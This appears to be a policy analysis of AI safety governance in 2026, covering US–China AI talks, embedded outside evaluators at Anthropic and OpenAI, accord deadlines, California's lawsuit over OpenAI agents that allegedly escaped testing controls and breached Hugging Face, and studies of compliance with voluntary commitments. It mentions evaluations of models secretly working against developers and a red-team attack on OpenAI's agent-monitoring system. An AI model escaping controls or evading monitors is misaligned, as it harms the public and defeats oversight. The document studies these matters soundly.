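This doesn't prove that Z.ai or DeepSeek broke a promise, because the Seoul text lets each company set its own limits and the Alliance's text sets none. Any company that publishes a model's weights, Western or Chinese, would also find it hard to stop others from removing the model's refusals.

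### The US–China dialogue

Governments might bring in developers that would never join a private agreement with their rivals. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held talks on AI alongside trade negotiations in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

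On 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

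Neither statement defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would count as one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he said both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents to them. The governments would then need a common threshold for reporting incidents to each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel.

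The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government could convince the other that a break-in by runaway agents was not a deliberate attack. But the channel would not show whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down. It might affect developers mainly through the domestic reporting duties, since these would apply to Chinese and American companies alike.

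Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If testers in both countries used comparable methods, a common limit would at least be technically possible.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement mentions this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor such an agreement, according to TechRadar's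 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The day after the meeting, Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change from before the September summit, when he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He gave no details of the guardrails and no date for negotiating them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). udn reported that officials had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether that round took place.

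### Whether the leaders should act without their closest rivals

Supporters argue that an agreement among the leading developers is worth having while they stay ahead. AISI describes their lead as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become freely available. Opponents argue that such an agreement is self-defeating if the closest rivals stay out. Trump long opposed regulation, saying it would help China take the lead, and Bessent says American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

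Who is right depends partly on how much the principle slows developers down. If outside testing delays every model by a month while work on the next one continues, the leaders' advantage shrinks by a month once and then stays the same. With a lead of four to seven months, they can accept that. Pacing shrinks the lead for as long as it continues. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment research, but the lead is too short for that unless the followers slow down as well.

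The agreement can make everyone less safe only if the outsider is also more dangerous than the companies it overtakes. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if the leaders race, 10% if they slow down and stay ahead, and 40% if they slow down and a careless outsider overtakes them. Slowing down then reduces the risk if the chance of being overtaken is below one third. If the outsider is only as careless as the leaders would be in a race, the chance of disaster after it overtakes them is also 20%, so slowing down never increases the risk, though it may cost the leaders a lot of money. Weak safeguards on Chinese open-weight models are good evidence of a danger from misuse, but much weaker evidence about whether the same companies would lose control of a more powerful model.

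A longer lead would give the leading developers more time, but it might not make their rivals easier to bring into an agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident that America is ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

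A rule that slowed everyone equally would also keep China in second place. The Chinese economist Cui Fan, quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. An agreement among democracies alone might also meet resistance. China's foreign ministry has asked countries not to form exclusive groups on AI, according to UA.News' *Китай призвал не создавать блоки в развитии ИИ*.

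The American government is trying to lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Rules introduced in November 2026 also cover chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If the rules work, American companies could slow down for longer before a Chinese rival caught up. But China's Commerce Ministry says the rules violate understandings between Trump and Xi and has threatened countermeasures, so the rules could also make it harder to bring Chinese developers into an agreement.

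## Outside evaluators and legal duties

Companies that join an agreement also have to worry that other members will break it, because they can rarely see whether the others are complying. Outside checks reduce this worry by exposing a breach before the companies that complied have lost much.

The first version of the two-company example shows roughly how much this helps. Suppose an evaluator reveals any breach halfway through the period, and the company that kept the promise then drops it too. That company now gets 3.5, the average of 2 for keeping the promise alone and 5 for when both drop it. The company that cheated gets 6.5 instead of 8. The probability that the rival keeps its promise now has to be only 0.3, down from 0.6, for a company to do as well by keeping its own promise as by breaking it.

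Early detection matters even more if a company that drops the promise while others keep it gets 12, because without detection no amount of trust was enough to make keeping the promise the better choice. With the evaluator, the company that cheats gets 8.5, and keeping the promise becomes the better choice once the probability exceeds 0.5. But evaluators have this effect only if they can find a breach and are free to reveal it quickly, which depends on the terms on which companies admit them.

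### Who gets in and what they see

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR, a Californian non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, once tested models before release under informal arrangements. Anthropic compares the newer practice of embedding evaluators inside developers to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Unlike banks, which can't choose their examiners, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators.

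Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what evaluators need, including expertise and independence. They should neither hold shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. In September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed minimum conditions in a public letter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Under those conditions, frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds.

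By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be the only frontier developers that had admitted evaluators under such a scheme. The White House Accord commits Google, Meta and xAI to hiring an outside auditor, but that auditor need not have employee-like access.

| Developer | Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Employee-like | No veto, narrow redactions |
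| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model tests, alignment, safeguards | Limited so far | Limited so far |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological risks | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Selected models and data, approved staff, four months | Two reports, with redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Models and records from that run | Unclear |
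| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models and tests, six weeks | Nothing about internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", not defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some findings public |

METR's six staff at Anthropic have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

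OpenAI's terms are much narrower than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to meet more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

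In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's commitment. All three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had apparently dismissed them over information they shared while working with outsiders. Other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

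As thezvi notes, none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether OpenAI is following its own safety practices and commitments. Their findings could make OpenAI's models safer while giving Anthropic little reason to be more confident that OpenAI keeps its promises. METR's role at Anthropic does cover the company's practices, so OpenAI can learn more about Anthropic's conduct than Anthropic can about OpenAI's.

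### What evaluators can publish

NDTV reports that both companies had sought considerable control over publication because they feared leaking trade secrets. This fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic eventually gave up any veto over METR's findings. It can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to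 confirm something.

Redactions can matter a great deal when a company has promised to slow down. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This work was separate from the embedded scheme, but METR had interviewed staff and studied internal data over about 11 weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about its estimates. If AI companies had agreed to slow down, each would want that detail about its rivals.

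### Who pays the evaluators

Critics have questioned whether METR and Accenture are independent of Anthropic. The American Conservative claims that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

METR states on its site that it is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. Its list of more than a dozen supporters does not name Open Philanthropy but ends with "many others", so it doesn't settle whether Open Philanthropy supports METR. METR adds in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks.

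METR accepts a significant amount of free use of developers' models. Much of its work would be harder if a developer withdrew this along with METR's access, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with developers. Money is a less likely source of pressure, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for such work. The American Conservative seems to have misread this figure as a fee when it reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Anthropic does fund Accenture's evaluations directly for now, but The Straits Times reports that Anthropic wants pooled or government money to replace this arrangement in the long term.

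It is unclear how much Accenture receives. Its main business includes helping companies deploy AI, so it may find it harder than METR to avoid other commercial dealings with the developers it evaluates.

### After a bad finding

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published the review and an updated version in May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect the changes they had discussed.

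The finding led to a public disagreement and the prospect of a better report. METR found only that Anthropic's argument was too weak, not that the model was dangerous, so the case doesn't show what would happen after a more alarming discovery. None of the terms announced so far appears to let an evaluator delay a release. A company that ignored a bad finding would face criticism from customers, employees and regulators, and its rivals might relax their own precautions.

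Evaluators can also miss things. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). More time on a narrower task seems to help. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses.

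### The accord's deadlines

The White House task force on AI met with the accord's six signatories on 3 December and set the first dates for carrying it out. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the wording.

By 31 December 2026, the companies are to:

- form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety
- announce how they will put in place internal controls that keep models from entering other systems unexpectedly

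By 31 January 2027, they are to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls
- "aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance

The last item is only an aim, so a company could miss it without strictly breaking its promise. The first deadline also requires only a plan for the controls.

LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said in October that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing involving AI, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Missing a deadline under a voluntary accord may not count as wrongdoing. The White House set up the task force for only 120 days from mid-October, so unless its term is extended, it will expire less than two weeks after the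 second deadline.

The dates are still useful because they make failure easy to see. From 1 January, a reporter can ask each company who its auditor is.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

A company's voluntary promise can have legal consequences. Consumer-protection laws forbid businesses to mislead the public, so a company that falsely says it constantly supervises dangerous tests may have broken these laws, even if it had no legal duty to supervise the tests.

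On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, despite having assured the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

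California makes two claims against OpenAI. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a claim that does not depend on any promise by the company. OpenAI replied that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

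California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court treated each of the 80 or so incidents that OpenAI reported as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter more than the fines.

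Florida has sued OpenAI and Altman on similar grounds. Its Attorney General alleges that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe while disregarding experts' warnings. That case concerns harm to users, so it is less relevant to promises to prevent catastrophes.

This kind of law works best against specific statements. A court can check whether anyone was watching a test, but it can hardly establish that a company doesn't "take safety seriously". Enforcement also comes late, usually after something has gone wrong and an attorney general has investigated.

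### Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53 turns promises into legal duties more directly. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first American law to regulate frontier developers. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

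SB 53 largely leaves each company to decide how strict its framework is. A company that has promised outside testing before every release can remove the promise, but it must publish the revised framework and explain the change within 30 days. The law therefore does more to prevent undisclosed breaches than to prevent weak rules.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates a state office to oversee frontier developers, requires them to register, and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. According to Dario Amodei, Illinois's SB 315 is another transparency law, which brings the number of states with such duties to at least three.

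Companies responded by writing separate documents for the regulators. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which covers both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

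A separate document can make compliance easier to check, but it may limit what a regulator can enforce under SB 53. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that the promise was never part of the framework the law requires. It could still face a deception claim, since a public promise can mislead people whichever document it is in.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic asked for binding rules

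Both companies went further in 2026 and asked for national laws. Anthropic had already told the Trump administration in March 2025 that developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks. Google asked the administration to override state laws on frontier models, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*.

By June 2026, Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that outside evaluators test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could then block or reverse a release, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

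OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published the same month, proposed a milder system. It would apply the state laws' approach nationally and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that CAISI's test would be compulsory but could not stop a release, and that developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The federal rules would also override the states' rules. The institute warns that Congress could remove working state laws before the tests and definitions needed for the federal system exist.

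In September OpenAI pressed the case more urgently. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements and endorsed four more California bills, including one that would create a process for designating qualified independent assessors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not supported some of these bills before and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

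The companies say they asked for these rules out of concern about safety, and the timing fits. Amodei cites the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, and Lehane was writing less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Some of the rules would also inconvenience the companies. Amodei's proposal would let a government stop Anthropic's releases. Lehane wanted companies to notify any organisation whose security their models had breached, a duty that would have applied to OpenAI that summer.

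A company that already takes precautions also benefits when its rivals have to take them. Amodei wrote in his September essay, quoted by The American Conservative, that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In the two-company example, an enforced law raises the probability that the rival keeps the promise and lowers the reward for dropping it. This motive is compatible with concern about safety, since a company that sincerely wants to slow down needs equal terms to do so.

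The companies may also want to shape rules that they expect anyway. The two June proposals give this view some support, because each suits the company that made it. Anthropic was already paying for the kind of testing it wanted to make compulsory, while OpenAI's version would have spared it from stricter state laws and from a regulator that could block its models. The suspicion that the companies want to keep out newcomers fits less well with Lehane's proposal, which would exempt startups and small developers.

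The companies also risked fairly little by asking for regulation. President Trump had rejected new rules in favour of voluntary audits and internal controls, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*, so neither company was likely to face a strict federal law soon. The California bills had already passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them. The companies' lobbying on a strict bill with a real chance of becoming law would be better evidence of their motives.

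### Whether legal duties make companies promise less

If regulators can punish a company for breaking its own promises, its lawyers may advise it to promise as little as possible. SB 53 seems especially open to this problem because companies write the framework they must follow. A developer that set itself a high standard could be fined for missing it, while a careless one could avoid a fine by promising little.

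The separate compliance documents are some evidence for the objection, since they let a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the text written for the law. In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The timing fits the objection, but Anthropic was also under growing competitive pressure.

Companies also weakened promises before those promises were enforceable. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety protection by the time a model reached the third. When it released Claude 4 Opus with third-level protections in May 2025, it had not published all the details it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and said its current one did include capability thresholds for the fourth level.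 The release came about four months before SB 53 became law, so the law can't have been the reason for the change.

Developers also kept making new promises after SB 53 took effect. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both made fairly specific public commitments to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's terms in November were narrower than Altman's pledge. California's lawsuit can't explain why, because the state filed it only on the day OpenAI signed the agreements, but the state's earlier investigation might have made OpenAI more cautious.

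A modest legal duty can reduce a risk more than an ambitious voluntary promise if the company is more likely to comply with it. Suppose a promise would reduce a risk by 40% if kept, but the company has only a 30% chance of keeping it. On average, the promise reduces the risk by 12%. If a legal duty would reduce the same risk by 20% and the company has a 90% chance of complying, the average reduction is 18%.

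Legislators can also avoid much of the problem by setting the minimum themselves. Under a law like the one Amodei proposed in June, a company could not escape outside testing by leaving it out of its framework. The law would still need to let companies promise more than the minimum without punishing them for every honest failure, perhaps by fining them only for breaches they conceal or fail to correct.

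## Whether companies carry out what they accepted

Researchers have checked how far AI companies acted on two sets of voluntary promises, one made to the White House in 2023 and one at the Seoul summit in 2024. They had to rely mostly on what the companies chose to publish.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

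- look for dangers by attacking their own models, with the help of outside experts
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and can't do
- do research on risks to society
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

The text was three pages long. It didn't specify how much testing or security was enough, and nobody had the job of checking.

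Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

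The commitment on model weights shows how this worked. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The text asked for three things, which became three indicators:

| What the text asked for | What earned a point | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep weights in a secure environment | Controls that protect the weights themselves, not just general computer security | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
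| Detect threats from insiders | A detection programme that covers the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
| Limit access to staff who need it | Limits on access to the weights, not just to code or data | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI therefore scored 67% on this commitment, and Amazon and Google scored 33%. The average across all 16 companies was 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. These figures count the software company Palantir as a zero. Elsewhere in the paper, Palantir gets full marks by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it doesn't develop frontier models. Scoring it that way raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero.

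The average across all 30 indicators was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Nvidia scored 50%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Default scores also raise the average for marking AI-generated sound and images, which at 92% is the highest of any commitment. Half the companies made no models that produce either, so they received full credit automatically. The other half averaged about 84%. Anthropic received four points by default. Without those four indicators, it would have met 20 out of 26, or 77%.

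### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Anthropic missed the point for limiting access because its policy described tools for managing access without specifying that they restricted access to weights, though the company may well have restricted it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to tell thieves how it guards its models. Still, for each of the three security measures, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

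The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market. A company that never built the most powerful model could argue that it never had to do anything. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best one. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, whichever version it had signed.

A point can also be misleading. Where the wording was vague, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing the opposite elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because all belonged to the same government-run consortium.

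Several companies published their own accounts of how they had kept the commitments. Meta claimed to have shared information about risks by publishing material on its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit for this only when the information wasn't already public. They preferred a page on which Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. They also describe an earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which in 2024 asked the first seven signatories what they had done and received six replies. The magazine found progress on testing and watermarking, but less on sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws.

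The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten. The forum may have helped, since it publishes technical guidance partly to help companies meet such commitments. But four of the six founded it in the same month they signed the commitments, and companies already inclined towards safety work would probably have done both. The members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write documents. Membership earned points on two indicators about sharing information, but leaving these out narrows the gap only from 34 percentage points to about 30.

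Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

### A promise with a deadline

The Seoul commitments were easier to check because they required each signatory to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The signatories also agreed to be open about how they carried out the commitments, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

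In March 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies with published frameworks, although xAI's was still a draft. Eight of the 20 signatories had not published one by November, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises, found that most of the original 16 signatories had failed on at least one part of the commitments. It named Meta among them, although Meta had published a framework.

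The frameworks themselves often require little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria, which covered how a company identifies, measures, reduces and governs risks. The median score was about 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The paper also found much of the wording too vague to predict what a company would do or to check whether it had kept its word.

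These scores measure what companies wrote, and there is much less evidence about what they did. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its own framework. When the paper appeared, Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance with their frameworks.

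### Grades from outside experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than whether companies kept their promises. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best from A to F against a fixed standard, weighting the indicators as they chose. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six area grades.

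The table shows the results alongside the companies' records on the two sets of promises. The numbers in brackets are scores on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Seoul framework, June 2026 | Index grade, December 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
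| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C+ | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Published | C | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | Published | D | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Signed, not published | D | D− (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | D− | D− (0.87) | No |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | D | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | D | F (0.47) | No |
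| Mistral AI | Did not sign | Signed, not published | Not graded | F (0.33) | No |

The leading companies did best on sharing information, where Anthropic got a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B−. They did worst on plans for keeping control of AI that matches or surpasses people, where none got above a D+. The experts also found that no company had tested, in controlled trials, how much its flagship model helps people cause serious harm. Almost none had let independent experts review its safety evaluations.

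In the survey, Anthropic said that it had put most of the policies in its framework into practice. OpenAI disclosed that many of its staff had been using the model for some time before outside testers finished. It also said that no written policy required it to notify any outside body, although California law has required reports of serious incidents since January. The Future of Life Institute could not verify such answers and had to assume they were true.

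Disclosing less lowers a company's grade here too. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't answer the survey, so missing information may explain part of the fall. But the experts also criticised gaps in its testing and cited reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of minors. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers became less open about their models in 2025, after becoming more open the year before. Such a change could lower companies' scores on any index based on public evidence, even if their safety hadn't worsened.

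Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score 0.02 below the value of a C+. The institute had also added two indicators and one expert since the previous edition, so the two editions' grades aren't strictly comparable.

The institute is also not neutral, since it called for a pause in 2023. It gives companies credit on one indicator for answering its own survey, and on another for endorsing a statement it organised in October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support. Peng Zhang of Z.ai was the only chief executive of the nine companies to sign, but Z.ai had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul, which was a far less strict commitment.

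Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused mainly on another finding, that four leading companies had weakened earlier promises to pause. This complicates any count of kept promises, because a company can't break a promise it has withdrawn, so its record could improve even as it promises less.

### Reading a code of ethics

Principles might also work by changing what individual employees decide. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers how they would respond to 11 short cases that each raised an ethical problem. Some participants were told to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computer scientists.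 Their answers did not differ significantly from the control group's. According to NC State (2018), the researchers' university, Murphy-Hill still thought it admirable for the ACM to maintain a good code, but he wondered what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

The result doesn't rule out a modest effect. If the 168 participants had formed two equal groups and answered each case with yes or no, a comparison on one case would reliably detect only differences of about 22 percentage points or more. Combining the 11 cases makes the test more sensitive, but it could still miss a small effect.

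Conclusions about companies are harder to draw. The participants had no launch date, manager or bonus to worry about, and these pressures might make a code even less effective in real life. But a company can do much more with a principle than ask its staff to consider it. It can require a test before release, give someone the power to stop a launch and discipline people who ignore the rules. The experiment tested none of these measures, but it suggests that a company that "adopts" a text like the Dumfries House Principles just by sending it to all its engineers shouldn't expect much to change.

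McNamara and colleagues also asked whether participants knew of news stories about misconduct like that in the cases. Those who did were less likely to say they would behave that way themselves, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises research on software development. However, the sample was very small. The researchers also didn't choose who had read the news, so the difference may exist because people who care about ethics pay more attention to such stories.

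### Which promises companies carry out

Companies left the most evidence of keeping promises that took little effort or helped their business. All 16 White House signatories published what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. All but Apple published a list of improper uses, which may protect them if a customer misuses a model. The eight companies that had to mark AI-generated images and sound could use an existing industry standard, and six of them sat on the steering committee of the group that develops it.

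Companies provided much less evidence of measures that might obstruct a launch or that outsiders can't see. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and both had signed agreements to do so with the US AI Safety Institute. Having a specific organisation to receive the information may help, but two companies are too few to be sure.

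Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit the kind of company that makes them and require public evidence. This would make them easier to check, but it is less clear that precise wording makes companies more likely to comply. The commitment on model weights was among the more specific and had the lowest score, while 11 of the 16 companies got the point for the vaguer promise of "protecting children". The comparison is unfair because companies have reasons to keep their security measures secret, which lowers the first score, and almost any effort satisfies a vague promise, which raises the second.

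The best evidence that a promise changed companies' behaviour comes from the Seoul deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise can't have caused those. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their first ones in February 2025, the month the deadline fell. They might have done so eventually anyway, but the timing is hard to explain without the promise. However, nobody has shown that the promise made any model safer. The EU and California have since required many of these companies by law to have such frameworks, so later compliance is little evidence that the voluntary promise had an effect.

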